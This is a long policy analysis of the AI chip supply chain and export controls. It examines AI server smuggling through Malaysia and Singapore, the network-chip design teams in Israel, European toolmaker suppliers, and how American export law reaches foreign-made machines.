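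Smugglers do not apply for permits, so to enforce the rule against them, an officer has to notice that a box labelled as ordinary computer parts holds an AI server. At $300,000 for a server with eight accelerators, $390 million would buy 1,300 servers with 10,400 accelerators. These would fit in a few dozen shipping containers, and Port Klang, Malaysia's largest port, handles more than 14 million standard containers a year. Officers therefore need tips, payment records and lists of serial numbers far more than extra staff to open containers.

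### Enforcement in Singapore

Singapore's best-known case involves servers worth $390 million. Singapore opened an investigation after an anonymous tip. In February 2025 police raided 22 places, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to suppliers about who would use the servers. K. Shanmugam, then the law minister, told reporters that the servers came from Dell and Supermicro, probably contained NVIDIA chips, and had gone on to Malaysia. He did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. Singapore asked the American and Malaysian governments for information.

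The fraud charge fits Singapore's policy on export controls. The government says it has no duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls, but it expects companies in Singapore to respect them and will not let anyone use the country to evade them by deception. Under this charge, prosecutors have to prove that the men deceived their suppliers, but not that a chip reached China, which would be much harder. A fraud charge like this one would fail if the seller knew where the goods were going, because nobody would have deceived it.

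In October 2025 Singapore's police confirmed that they were also investigating Megaspeed, a data centre company that had bought about $2 billion of NVIDIA's products. American officials wanted to know whether all of these products were still in the data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia for which Megaspeed had bought them. NVIDIA said it had found no sign of diversion, and Megaspeed said it followed the law. The case illustrates how borders complicate enforcement, because the company's offices were in Singapore but investigators would have to go to Malaysia or Indonesia to count the chips.

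### Capacity can move, a border can't

A coalition that lost access to Malaysia's packaging plants could pay to replace all the lost capacity. This might take most of a year for ordinary chips and two to four years for advanced packaging, and some customers would suffer in the meantime.

The coalition can't replace Malaysian customs in the same way. The US can forbid the re-export of a server from Port Klang, punish the American seller and block further sales to the buyer. But only Malaysian officers can open the container, and only a Malaysian court can order a search of the warehouse. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security pointed out that the US agency in charge of export controls had only one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Even if the agency sent more, they would need Malaysia's permission to inspect anything there.

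Smugglers can quite easily route shipments around Malaysia. A new route needs a shell company and a willing freight agent, and some of the shipments in American indictments were already going through Thailand. Strict enforcement in Malaysia and Singapore would raise smugglers' costs and delay them, but it would stop them only if neighbouring countries were strict as well. A denial coalition therefore needs working customs cooperation across the whole region, including with states that make no chips.

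That cooperation does not require membership. Singapore has signed Pax Silica, but it was Malaysia, a non-signatory, that introduced a permit specifically for American AI chips.

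## Israel: chip design teams inside foreign companies

Israel contributes to AI hardware mainly through several thousand engineers. Most work for American companies, especially NVIDIA and Amazon, and design chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. In principle, the engineers could do this work in another country, whereas a coalition needs Malaysia and Singapore partly for their ports, which can't be moved. Israel also produces measuring machines for chip factories.

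### Why the links between accelerators matter

A big training run uses thousands of accelerators at once. In the simplest arrangement, each one holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. It calculates gradients, which are numbers showing how to adjust each of the model's parameters. The accelerators have to average their gradients before the next step to keep the copies identical, and they wait until the average arrives.

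Take a model with 70 billion parameters and two bytes for each gradient, or 140 gigabytes in all. In the usual method each accelerator sends roughly twice that amount, 280 gigabytes. A connection of 400 gigabits a second carries 50 gigabytes a second, so the exchange takes 5.6 seconds. If the calculation takes 10 seconds (an assumed figure), faster accelerators alone help less than one might expect:

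| | Calculation | Exchange | Whole step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 10 s | 5.6 s | 15.6 s |
| Accelerators twice as fast, same network | 5 s | 5.6 s | 10.6 s |
| Accelerators and network both twice as fast | 5 s | 2.8 s | 7.8 s |

Doubling the speed of the accelerators makes training only about 1.5 times as fast. Real systems do better because they start sending gradients before the calculation is finished and split the model so that each accelerator has fewer to send. But splitting a model creates more traffic, since accelerators that share a layer must exchange intermediate results many times in every step. NVIDIA keeps most of this traffic inside a rack, where NVLink gives each latest-generation accelerator 1.8 terabytes a second in each direction, nine times the bandwidth of its connection to the outside network.

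A single slow link can hold up the whole run. The *Business* section of NVIDIA's annual filing mentions systems in which hundreds of thousands of accelerators work as one computer. At that size some cable is always failing or congested, so the network chips have to route data around it without losing any.

### What the Israeli teams design

Mellanox, based in Yokneam in northern Israel, became known for InfiniBand, a fast network for supercomputers. NVIDIA bought it for about $7 billion in 2020 and now relies on the former Mellanox teams for much of its current platform, Vera Rubin. In March, NVIDIA (2026) announced that the platform's seven new chips were in full production. *Nvidia CEO presents almost all-Israeli supercomputer*, an article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, credits four of them to the Yokneam centre.

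| Chip | Job | Israeli part in the design |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink 6 Switch | Connects accelerators within a rack | Main |
| ConnectX-9 | Connects a server to the network outside the rack | Main |
| Spectrum-6 | Directs traffic between racks | Main |
| BlueField-4 | Takes over network, storage and security work from the CPU | Main |
| Vera | CPU | Partial |
| Rubin | Accelerator | None reported |
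| Groq 3 | Accelerator for running finished models | None reported |

Calcalist, another Israeli business paper, names the same four. Both papers have some reason to play up local work, and "developed in Israel" does not rule out help from other sites. BlueField-4, for example, contains a version of NVIDIA's Grace CPU. But the claim fits NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), which reports that about 6,000 of the company's employees, or one in seven, are in the region and work primarily on networking products.

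Those products have become a large business. Globes' *Nvidia Israel head* (2026) reports a claim, made at a conference on 1 December, that the Israeli operations had accounted for about 18 percent of NVIDIA's revenue for three quarters in a row. In the quarter to April, NVIDIA's revenue from data centre networking was $14.8 billion, also 18 percent of its $81.6 billion total. The conference figure therefore probably assigns all networking sales to Israel, which would overstate the Israeli share of the work. Still, networking revenue had tripled in a year, while revenue from data centre processors had grown by 77 percent.

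Amazon's Israeli teams come from Annapurna Labs, a start-up it bought in 2015. *How Amazon became one of the world's top chip companies*, an article by Schultz on Amazon's website, reports that the company's own chips now bring in revenue at a rate of more than $25 billion a year. According to Fortune (2025), Annapurna designed the Trainium2 accelerator and Project Rainier, a supercomputer with hundreds of thousands of these chips that Amazon built with the AI company Anthropic.

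But Annapurna is no longer purely Israeli. TRT World's *Amazon bets on Texas and custom Trainium chips to challenge Nvidia* (2026) describes work on the latest Trainium at its laboratory in Austin. Calcalist's *Amazon and AWS CEOs make under-the-radar visit to Israel R&D center* says the Haifa centre has hundreds of employees and a key role in AI chips, so Trainium seems to be a joint Israeli and American product. There is a better case for calling Graviton, Amazon's Arm-based CPU, mainly Israeli. Globes' *Nafea Bshara*, a profile of one of Annapurna's founders, says engineers developed it in Israel, and Amazon's *Chip Design Engineer, Graviton Team* (2026), a job advertisement from July, is for a post in Tel Aviv.

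Buyers can't always avoid depending on Israel by switching from NVIDIA to a competitor. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* lists Broadcom, Cisco, AMD and Marvell among its competitors in networking. Cisco's Silicon One chips come from a team it acquired with the Israeli start-up Leaba in 2016, and Broadcom's Jericho chips come from Dune Networks, an Israeli company it bought in 2009. But Broadcom designs its Tomahawk switches mainly in California, and AMD's network cards were developed from those of Pensando, a Californian start-up.

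Intel also has large design teams in Israel that have developed several generations of its main processors. Globes credits these teams with the country's supply of CPU specialists, some of whom presumably now work on Vera.

### Measuring tools and optical chips

A chip factory has to measure its wafers throughout production because an unnoticed mistake at one step could ruin weeks of work. Nova, in Rehovot, makes tools that shine light on a wafer and calculate the shape and thickness of tiny structures from the reflection. Camtek, in Migdal HaEmek, makes machines that inspect the joints in advanced packages and high-bandwidth memory.

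In 2024 Nova had sales of $672 million and Camtek $429 million, each only a few percent of an inspection and measurement market worth well over $10 billion. The American company KLA has more than half of that market, and Onto Innovation, also American, competes directly with both Israeli firms.

As with Mellanox, classifying companies by nationality misses part of Israel's role. KLA develops and builds tools in Israel that check whether each layer of a chip lines up exactly with the one below. Applied Materials runs much of its inspection business from Rehovot. Hitachi and ASML sell competing tools, but chipmakers would need to qualify them, and all these suppliers would struggle to fill a sudden gap. Chipmakers could keep using the machines they already have, so a stoppage in Israel would mainly delay new factories and expansions. The United States also has some control over these tools,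 because since December 2024 a US rule has covered many chipmaking tools shipped from Israel to China.

Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli foundry, makes silicon photonic chips, which guide and modulate light in the optical modules that carry data between racks. It is one of the leading contract manufacturers of these chips, though there is no reliable public figure for its share. GlobalFoundries and TSMC compete with it, but a customer who switched would have to redesign the chip for the new foundry's process. Tower built up this business mainly at a factory in California, so even a complete shutdown in Israel would leave much of its photonics output intact.

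### What would be lost if a design team stopped work

The American parent companies own most of the intellectual property that their Israeli teams create, and both they and TSMC have copies of the finished designs. If every NVIDIA engineer in Israel stopped work, TSMC could keep making the network chips for Vera Rubin, just as it could keep making an Arm-based processor after a British export ban.

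Unfinished chips would be harder to hand to a new team. A new network chip typically takes around three years to develop. Engineers describe the circuits in code, spend much of the project simulating them to find errors, and then turn the code into a physical layout. They check the first samples from the foundry for faults that the simulations missed. They also write firmware, the software that runs inside the chip, and keep correcting it for years after the chip goes on sale. The files may all be on a server in California, but only the designers know the reasons for many of the choices in them. A new team could probably finish a chip that was almost ready for manufacture, but if the chip was only half done, it might do better to start again.

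A new chip design team may need about five years to get a product on sale, judging by Nuvia, the start-up in Arm's lawsuit against Qualcomm. Veterans of Apple's chip group founded Nuvia in 2019, and the first laptops with its cores went on sale in 2024. Nuvia switched from servers to laptops in that time, so another team might be faster. NVIDIA also has 31,000 research and development staff worldwide, some of whom could take over Israeli projects, and AI tools can now do more of the coding and checking.

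The existing engineers could also move. In October 2025 dozens of engineers from the Israeli chip start-up NeuroBlade joined Amazon, according to Calcalist's news page *Annapurna Labs*. They changed employers within the same country, though, and emigrating is a much bigger step. The Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency, counted about 8,300 technology workers who left the country for a long period between October 2023 and July 2024, roughly 2 percent of the total. An employer could attract more with visas and higher pay, but if so few left during a war, NVIDIA could hardly count on moving a whole team.

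We can use the earlier formula for a rough estimate of the damage. Suppose a replacement team needs five years (*R* = 60 months), and chips that are finished or nearly finished keep NVIDIA's network competitive for two (*B* = 24 months). For the other 36 months, new accelerators have to work with network chips a generation old. In the training example, that lengthens a step from 7.8 seconds to 10.6, so each system does 26 percent less work. With NVIDIA's 86 percent share of accelerators, the loss is:

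**0.86 × 0.26 × (60 − 24) ≈ 8 months**

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If NVIDIA could adapt a rival's switches within two years, the loss would be zero. If NVIDIA fell two generations behind, each system would do about half the work it should. The eight-month estimate is higher than the one for Arm but far lower than the 35.5 months for a five-year stoppage of Zeiss's mirrors.

### The wars since October 2023

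Israel's wars have suddenly taken some of these engineers away from work. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army called up more than 300,000 reservists. An estimated 10 to 15 percent or so of technology staff were called up. NVIDIA, which had about 3,700 employees in the region in early 2024, has not given a percentage in its annual reports. At the sector's rate, between 370 and 555 of them would have left for military service, some for months.

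The *2026 Annual Report* describes the result as "limited disruption" to product development or operations, with no significant effect on the business. A company has an interest in reassuring its investors, but they could sue if it misled them. NVIDIA's product dates are better evidence. In January 2026 it promised Vera Rubin for the second half of the year, and by 17 November it could report that the system had shipped. Its Israeli teams must have done much of their work on the network chips during the war. The previous generation, Blackwell, was seriously delayed in 2024, but the cause was a design flaw in the accelerator itself.

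Nova's sales rose by 30 percent in 2024 and Camtek's by 36 percent, so their factories must also have kept building and shipping machines. ASML's annual report for 2025 describes the impact of regional tensions on its operations as limited. This is weak evidence about design teams, because ASML does not develop its main products in Israel.

NVIDIA expanded in Israel during the fighting. By July 2026 it had more than 6,000 employees there at five research centres, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia inaugurates expanded Beersheba R&D center*. It probably would not have hired so many people if it had found the teams unreliable.

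All this is good evidence that a design centre can cope when perhaps a seventh of its staff are away and everyone expects them back. We can infer little from it about losing the whole team, since the people who remained knew the projects and could cover for their colleagues. NVIDIA may also have postponed work on later chips, which outsiders wouldn't see for a few years. The tool factories may have been lucky. In June 2025 an Iranian missile destroyed laboratories at the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, the same town as Nova. A hit on a factory could have stopped deliveries for months, whereas engineers who lose an office can work elsewhere.

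### Does Israel hold a chokepoint?

Christopher Cytera, a technology executive writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington, judges that neither Singapore nor Israel holds a significant chokepoint in AI. He makes this claim in one sentence, without giving reasons, in an article about Pax Silica, which both countries have signed.

He seems to be right about Singapore's factories, because plants in other countries could eventually take over their work. Singapore's customs service is harder to replace, but it is not an input to chipmaking.

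Israel is a closer call, because its network chip design looks like a chokepoint when judged by concentration and replacement time. The company that supplies most of the world's accelerators relies on Israel for four of the seven chips in its newest platform, and two of its main networking rivals also have important teams there. Building a replacement team could take five years. Statistics that sort companies by headquarters count nearly all of this work as American, so an analyst who starts from market shares will easily miss it.

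The case is much weaker on substitution. Customers can buy other networks, or use last year's chips and accept slower training, and nobody can stop TSMC from making a design it already has. Cytera is therefore right about the supply of AI systems today. Over several years, though, losing the Israeli teams could have a fairly "significant" effect by noticeably slowing the improvement of new systems.

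A US-led denial coalition would get most of what it needs without Israel, because NVIDIA and Amazon own the designs and must follow American export rules wherever their engineers work. Without Israel, the coalition would have less control over expertise outside American companies. Huawei bought an Israeli networking firm, Toga Networks, in 2016, and an engineer who leaves NVIDIA could take a job with a Chinese employer. Israel's government is best placed to prevent that, as Germany's is with former Zeiss staff.

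Admitting Israel to a supply club would do little to protect the design teams, because the main dangers are a worse war and a decision by the parent company to move the work. The Globes article *מה יעלה בגורל הקמפוס של אנבידיה בישראל אם יגיע מנכ"ל חדש?* (ינאי-לויזון, 2026) notes that Jensen Huang strongly supported the Israeli centre as NVIDIA's chief executive and that his removal could affect it. The company now has an interim chief executive, Colette Kress. NVIDIA could reduce the risk from war without a treaty by training a second team in another country.

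A more practical reason for members of a limits agreement to include Israel is that inspectors would need its permission to count the accelerators there. NVIDIA announced in November that it and its partners would install more than 200,000 in the country by 2030. Such an agreement might also cap the size of AI systems by requiring network chips to block connections among more than a set number of accelerators. The engineers in Yokneam would be the obvious people to build that limit into the chips, but NVIDIA's management in California could order the work whether or not Israel had signed.

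Israeli membership could also make other states less willing to join. A denial coalition would need Malaysia's customs officers, but Malaysia has no diplomatic relations with Israel and has banned Israeli-owned ships from its ports.

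## How far down the supply chain the list goes

Germany's case for a seat in a coalition depends largely on Zeiss being the sole supplier of ASML's optics. But ASML has many other sole suppliers, so a coalition needs some rule for how far down the supply chain seats should go. If each of these suppliers earned its home country a seat, Austria and Switzerland would soon have as good a claim as Germany, and so would the countries that supply the Austrian and Swiss firms.

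This cut-off problem is smaller than ASML's total of 5,100 suppliers suggests, because ASML buys parts and modules from only about 900 of them. The other 4,200 provide things like temporary staff, transport and canteen services, according to ASML's *Integrated Report 2019*. Many of the 900 are in the same few countries, so a list of states would grow more slowly than a list of firms. Still, these are only the direct suppliers, and each of them has suppliers of its own.

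### Single sourcing, dual competence

ASML has a principle of "single sourcing, dual competence", under which it buys a part from one firm but tries to make sure that another could make it. *Meeting Moore's Law* (De Man, van Weele and colleagues, 2013), a study of ASML's supplier network, describes a similar policy of using several suppliers for each technological competence. For example, one firm might mill the frame for the mask and another the frame for the wafer. Each would be the only supplier of its frame, but either could learn to make the other's.

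Because ASML makes so few machines, it doesn't buy every part from two firms. Suppose a supplier has to spend €10 million on tooling and tests before it can deliver a part, and ASML needs 65 of them a year for five years. Spread over 325 parts, that spending would add about €31,000 to the cost of each. With two suppliers, ASML would pay for tooling and tests twice, which would add about €62,000 per part.

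ASML recovered within months after a fire at the end of 2018 damaged the factory of a sole supplier, which made electronic components and modules for it. ASML's production capacity suffered in the first quarter of 2019, but higher output in the second quarter made up for it, and the company met its target for the year. In Practise's *ASML* (2025), an interview with an unnamed insider, almost certainly describes the same fire, which destroyed half the factory of Prodrive, an electronics maker in Eindhoven. The next day, 100 people went there to save what they could and help the firm move.

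The insider adds that ASML's contracts with such suppliers let it take over the firm or its machines in an emergency. That would help little if a government had closed the factory, because ASML would need that government's permission to enter. The 2019 report also describes other safeguards. ASML has some suppliers deposit their designs with a third party, which can release them if the supplier fails, and it asks suppliers to hold extra stock in separate places. An export ban would not affect designs and stock that are already abroad.

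So a sole supplier is often just the firm that won the order. Zeiss is different because no other firm is known to be able to make its mirrors.

### A test with four conditions

A better rule than sole supply would give a state a seat for its input only if all of these hold:

1. Makers of leading AI chips need the input.
2. Replacing it would take longer than stocks last.
3. The state can stop the supply.
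4. No member already controls the input through its own firm or law.

The condition about stocks is *R* > *B* from the earlier formula. As written, it is too easy to meet, since an input with a seven-month replacement time and six months of stock would qualify. A coalition should therefore also require a minimum loss, perhaps three months of chip output. If the input is a machine, the machines already in factories serve as a kind of stock.

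What counts as a member's control depends on the coalition's purpose. If an American company owns an Austrian factory, it can refuse to sell the factory's machines to China, which is enough for a denial coalition. But it can't get the machines out of Austria if the Austrian government forbids their export, so a supply club would need a second factory somewhere else. By this test, Zeiss's mirrors would qualify Germany for a supply club, because Dutch law can't make a German factory deliver them.

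The test is only for inputs. Malaysia's customs service would fail it immediately, and a denial coalition would still want its help.

### Austria: mask writers and wafer bonders

IMS Nanofabrication, in Vienna, makes the machines that draw chip patterns on masks. A single electron beam would take too long to draw the billions of shapes on an EUV mask, so IMS splits the beam into more than 250,000 smaller ones and switches each on and off separately. Intel credits IMS with inventing this method and selling the first commercial machine in 2015.

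Chipmakers need multi-beam writers. Aki Fujimura, chief executive of D2S, which manages an industry group for electron-beam technology, said some years ago that these machines made practically all EUV masks used in production, according to TechInsights' *eBeam Initiative Survey Reports EUV Fueling Photomask Industry Growth*. TrendForce cites experts who think EUV production would halt without IMS's machines. That may be true if all the machines disappeared, but if Austria stopped exporting them, mask makers could keep using the ones they have. Chip factories could also keep printing existing designs with existing masks. New chip designs would suffer first, because each needs a new set of masks, but only once mask makers ran short of capacity.

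Austria would add little to a denial coalition that already had the United States, because Intel, an American firm, bought IMS in 2015. Intel later sold nearly 20 percent of IMS to the investment firm Bain Capital and agreed to sell about 10 percent to TSMC (Intel, 2023). The TSMC deal left Intel with a majority, according to I-Connect007's *Intel to Sell Minority Stake in IMS Nanofabrication Business to TSMC* (2023). As long as Intel keeps that majority, the coalition indirectly covers IMS.

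The answer is less certain for a supply club, because Intel could not override an Austrian export ban. The club would have to rely on existing machines and on NuFlare, a Japanese company that also makes multi-beam writers. NuFlare would need time to expand, and its customers would have to qualify its machines. Austria could pass the test if demand for new masks grew quickly enough to use up the spare capacity.

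Austria's other candidate, EV Group, makes wafer bonders. Some join two finished wafers face to face, and others fix a wafer to a temporary carrier so that it doesn't break while being ground thin, as in the production of high-bandwidth memory. ASML expects bonding to spread because it lets chipmakers stack processors and memory. But if chipmakers could no longer buy from EV Group, they could keep using the machines they own and buy competing bonders from Tokyo Electron in Japan or SUSS MicroTec in Germany. They would lose time adapting their processes, but probably not enough output to justify giving Austria a seat in the coalition.

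### Switzerland and Britain: valves and pumps

Most etching and deposition happens in a vacuum. Valves seal the vacuum chamber and control the flow of gas, and they must do this without shedding particles that could ruin a chip. The Swiss company VAT has around 70 percent of the market for vacuum valves in chipmaking and related industries, according to its *Group results*. In 2016 it had around 50 percent, according to its *Our milestones*.

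VAT's *Empowering modern technologies* puts the valves at only 1 to 2 percent of the cost of a machine's parts, so a toolmaker saves very little by switching to a cheaper brand and could lose a lot if the new valve sheds particles. Switching is also slow. After a customer chooses a VAT valve for a new machine, it usually takes two to five years for sales to follow. A rival would presumably face a similar delay, though toolmakers would hurry in an emergency.

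So Switzerland meets the first two conditions fairly comfortably. Its weak point is that VAT is moving production abroad. In 2025 the company's factories in Malaysia produced valves worth CHF 400 million, compared with group sales of CHF 1,074 million. If the rest came from Switzerland, a Swiss ban would remove about 44 percent of the world's supply (0.70 × 0.63). If replacing these valves took two years and toolmakers had three months of stock, they would lose the equivalent of about nine months' production of new machines (0.44 × 21). Machines already in chip factories would keep running.

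VAT plans to raise its Malaysian capacity to around CHF 1.2 billion a year, more than the whole group sold in 2025. If it does, and if the Malaysian factories can run without Swiss parts and engineers, a Swiss ban would do much less damage. Toolmakers could also protect themselves by stockpiling valves. A full year's stock would cost only 1 to 2 percent of what they spend on parts annually.

A denial coalition has a stronger reason to include Switzerland. VAT makes 32 percent of its sales in China, and its direct sales to Chinese customers grew by 24 percent in 2025. American and Japanese toolmakers do not control the valves that VAT sells directly to their Chinese competitors. If a coalition restricted components as well as finished machines, it would need Swiss cooperation. It would probably need Malaysia's too, or VAT could fill the same orders from Penang.

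Vacuum pumps are a clearer case. They remove air and waste gases from the chambers day and night, and the gases are often corrosive and wear the pumps out. Chip factories couldn't go long without them, because a worn-out pump stops the machine it serves. Edwards, a British company, is the market leader. But the Swedish group Atlas Copco has owned Edwards since 2014, and Edwards makes most of its pumps for chip factories in South Korea. The British government could stop exports from Britain and perhaps the work of British engineers, but it could not close a Korean factory. Ebara of Japan and Pfeiffer Vacuum of Germany sell competing pumps. The UK's claim to a seat therefore still depends on Arm.

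### Belgium and France: research and special wafers

Imec, a research centre in Leuven, has a pilot line where chipmakers and toolmakers try out new processes years before using them in a factory. ASML reported that in 2020 imec used an ASML machine to print lines spaced 24 nanometres apart in a single exposure, which would otherwise require multi-patterning. In March 2025 ASML and imec signed a five-year partnership.

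Production of today's chips would continue if imec closed, because the companies that worked there already have the results. The harm would come later, as with Arm's future designs. Other research centres could take over some of the work. ASML also cooperates with CEA-Leti in France, Fraunhofer in Germany and several American universities, and its joint laboratory with imec for High-NA lithography is in the Netherlands. But it would be hard for any of these to replace imec as a neutral place for competing companies to work together. Including Belgium would therefore be more useful to a coalition that wanted to slow chip development ten years from now than to one concerned with today's chips.

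The French company Soitec makes wafers with a thin layer of silicon on top of an insulator. It shoots hydrogen into one wafer to create a weak layer just below the surface, bonds that wafer to a second one, and splits the first along the weak layer. Chipmakers use these wafers to make radio chips for phones. TSMC makes AI accelerators on ordinary silicon, so the accelerators themselves don't require Soitec's wafers.

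The optical links between servers depend to some extent on wafers of this type, because silicon photonic chips like Tower's use them. Shin-Etsu also makes the wafers, under licence from Soitec, and Soitec has a second factory in Singapore. A French ban could cause a shortage of optical modules until Shin-Etsu and the Singapore factory expanded production. Meanwhile, data centres could use copper cables over short distances and modules with other kinds of laser.

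Several of these answers could change:

| Holder | Why it falls short now | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| IMS (Austria) | Intel controls it | Intel sells its majority to a firm outside the coalition |
| EV Group (Austria) | Rivals sell similar machines | A new way of stacking chips works only on its bonders |
| VAT (Switzerland) | A growing share of its valves comes from Malaysia | The Malaysian factories turn out to need Swiss parts |
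| Edwards (UK) | It makes most of its pumps in South Korea | It moves production back to Britain |
| Imec (Belgium) | Today's chips don't depend on it | The coalition plans a decade ahead |
| Soitec (France) | Accelerators use ordinary wafers | Optical links become part of the accelerator package |

### Dependencies that nobody has noticed

Analysts can apply the test only to suppliers they have thought of, and some of the worst dependencies may go unnoticed until a factory burns down or a government bans an export. One could therefore argue that a coalition should admit states generously, as insurance against dependencies it has missed.

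I doubt this would give much protection, because nobody can know which states to admit when the risk is unknown. Admitting Austria and Switzerland would not help if the missing part came from a small firm in Slovenia. Membership also would not prevent fires. It would be better to ask toolmakers which parts come from a single site, how long each would take to replace, and how much stock they hold.

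ASML's experience with magnets shows how this can work even when the supplier's government is hostile. Its machines contain magnets made with rare-earth metals, which come from only a few places. According to *6 ingredients of a robust supply chain* (Middleton, 2023), an article on ASML's website, the company's engineers found a second mixture of metals that does the same job. In early 2024 ASML began preparing for Chinese restrictions on rare earths, and when China introduced them in 2025, ASML saw no material impact on its customers. China then suspended the restrictions for a year as part of a trade agreement, so ASML never had to get through a long stoppage. But it was better prepared than it would have been otherwise, and this didn't require admitting China to a coalition.

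Mapping is a lot of work, and in 2019 even ASML's business-continuity programme covered only a little over 200 of its 790 parts suppliers. ASML has since begun placing experienced employees at suppliers for four to six months, partly to learn about such dependencies. A government would find mapping harder, because a foreign firm has no duty to answer its questions and may regard its list of suppliers as a trade secret. This is the best argument for bringing in more states, since their governments could require firms to answer. But an agreement to share information would achieve this without giving every participant a vote on export controls.

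A map is also easier to revise than a membership list. VAT's share of its market rose from half to more than two-thirds in nine years, and the company now makes over a third of its output in Malaysia. A coalition choosing members in 2016 would have had little reason to consider Switzerland, and one that admitted Switzerland today might need Malaysia instead within a few years.

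## Who can stop the supply, and whether the threat gives leverage

Two of the four conditions for giving a state a seat are legal. The state must be able to stop the supply, and no member may already control the input through its own firm or law. Both depend on which countries' laws apply to a shipment, and one chipmaking tool can easily fall under the laws of two or three. A state may also have full legal power to stop a supply and still be unable to get anything in return for not using it.

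### Territory, ownership and American technology

A government can stop goods from leaving its territory, whoever owns the factory. It can also try to give orders to a company abroad owned by its citizens or firms. The United States goes further and applies its export law to many foreign products because they were made with American technology.

Having a domestic company own a key supplier gives a government little leverage on its own. In late May 2025 the US Commerce Department told the three main suppliers of chip-design software that they now needed licences to sell to China. One was Siemens EDA, formerly Mentor Graphics, which the German company Siemens bought in 2017. Because the business is based in the United States, Siemens had to restrict its Chinese customers' access, just as its American competitors did. The German government had no say in that requirement or in Washington's decision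 to drop it for all three companies about six weeks later, during a truce in the trade dispute with China.

Other recent cases fit the same pattern:

| Supply | Where the work happens | Owner's home | Who stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm's fastest cores for Alibaba, 2022 | Britain and the United States | Japan | Arm, expecting Britain and the United States to refuse licences |
| ASML's better DUV machines for China, 2023–24 | Netherlands | Netherlands | The Netherlands under American pressure, and the United States directly for some models |
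| Siemens EDA's software for China, 2025 | Mainly the United States | Germany | The United States |
| Nexperia's packaged chips, 2025 | China | China, through a Dutch company | China |

Japan and Germany had only ownership and made none of the decisions. In the Nexperia dispute, the Dutch government could block decisions at the company's headquarters, but this did not get any chips out of the factory in Dongguan.

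Ownership and nationality matter more when a state has a law based on them. Since October 2022, American citizens and companies have needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China, even if no American product is involved. ASML responded by telling its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a survey of export law by a Washington think tank, finds that allied countries have such rules only for weapons of mass destruction. A Dutch or German engineer can therefore legally do work in Shanghai that an American colleague would need a licence to do.

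### How American law reaches a foreign machine

American export law can apply to foreign-made goods under two main rules. One is the de minimis rule, under which a product needs a licence if more than a set share of its value comes from American parts that would themselves need a licence for the destination. The limit is usually 25 percent, including for most sales to China, but it is 10 percent for a few embargoed countries such as Iran and zero for certain products.

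The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) depends on how a product was made, not on the value of its parts. It covers specified foreign goods if they are the direct product of American technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose main equipment is such a product. In 2020 the United States used the rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei in Taiwan, because TSMC made them with American tools.

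Suppose an Israeli company sells a $4 million inspection machine to an advanced chip factory in China. The machine contains $600,000 of American parts that would need a licence for China, and a control chip that cost $8. A Taiwanese foundry made the chip using American equipment. (The prices are invented, and the example assumes that the machine is of a type the rules cover.)

| Rule | Calculation | American licence? |
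|---|---|---|
| De minimis at 25 percent | $600,000 / $4 million = 15 percent | No |
| De minimis at zero | Any controlled American part is enough | Yes |
| FDPR as extended in December 2024 | The $8 chip is enough | Yes |
| The same FDPR, if the company builds the machine in Germany and ships it from there | Germany is exempt | No |

The $8 chip accounts for 0.0002 percent of the machine's value. The December 2024 rule covers foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any amount of American-origin circuitry, and it counts a chip as American if it was made on American machines. CSIS points out that this includes practically every chip in the world, so the rule covers practically every modern chipmaking machine.

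One part of the rule covers listed types of equipment going to China and a few other destinations, and the other covers a wider range of tools going to particular Chinese companies. The Commerce Department exempted shipments from more than 30 countries, including Germany, the UK, the Netherlands and Japan, but not Israel, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea or Taiwan. The exemption depends on where the shipment starts, so ASML can send a machine to China from the Netherlands under a Dutch licence alone, but may need an American one to send the same machine from South Korea.

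The list of exempt countries is a poor guide to who holds chokepoints. Most of the 30 or so countries on it are European allies that make few or no chipmaking tools, while South Korea and Taiwan, two of the leading six, are missing. South Korea was left off even though it makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, but it could earn an exemption later by adopting controls equivalent to the American ones.

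Under the rule, the United States already controls many of the tools shipped to China from Israel, Malaysia and Singapore. It exempts Germany and the UK and relies on them to control their own tool exports, though it could end the exemptions by changing a regulation.

### What the five states can do under their own laws

All five states can stop sensitive exports, and each has some way to go beyond the goods on international control lists.

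| State | Main law | How it can control something new |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | EU dual-use regulation, German foreign trade act | Add the item to a national list, or block one transaction for up to six months |
| United Kingdom | Export Control Act 2002 | Ministers amend the national list |
| Israel | Dual-use order of 2006, defence export law of 2007 | Ministries amend their lists |
| Singapore | Strategic Goods (Control) Act | Customs authorities amend the list; the catch-all clause covers only weapons of mass destruction |
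| Malaysia | Strategic Trade Act 2010 | Amend the list, or use the catch-all clause as in July 2025 |

National lists matter because the international ones change slowly. Adding an item to the Wassenaar list can take three years, since every member has to agree and Russia is a member. Article 9 of the EU regulation lets a member state control an unlisted item on its own for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used this power for its lithography controls in 2023. Germany put some chip and quantum technologies on a national list in July 2024, after the UK did something similar that April.

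The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 also gives ministers a power that suits a company like Arm, because they can block a transfer of intellectual property as well as the purchase of a company. Their first prohibition under the act, in July 2022, stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensor technology to a company in Beijing.

American pressure did much to shape Israel's defence export law. In 2000 Israel cancelled the sale of an airborne radar system to China because the United States objected. It passed the stricter law after another dispute with the United States, over drones. Israel could in principle refuse American requests on chip tools, but its record suggests it wouldn't hold out for long.

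None of these states has export controls that reach beyond its borders. CSIS finds no meaningful equivalent of the FDPR in any allied country it surveyed, and cites Japan as an example of what can happen without one. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for several chipmaking chemicals going to South Korea. Japanese firms legally defeated much of the purpose by moving production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, where the requirement did not apply.

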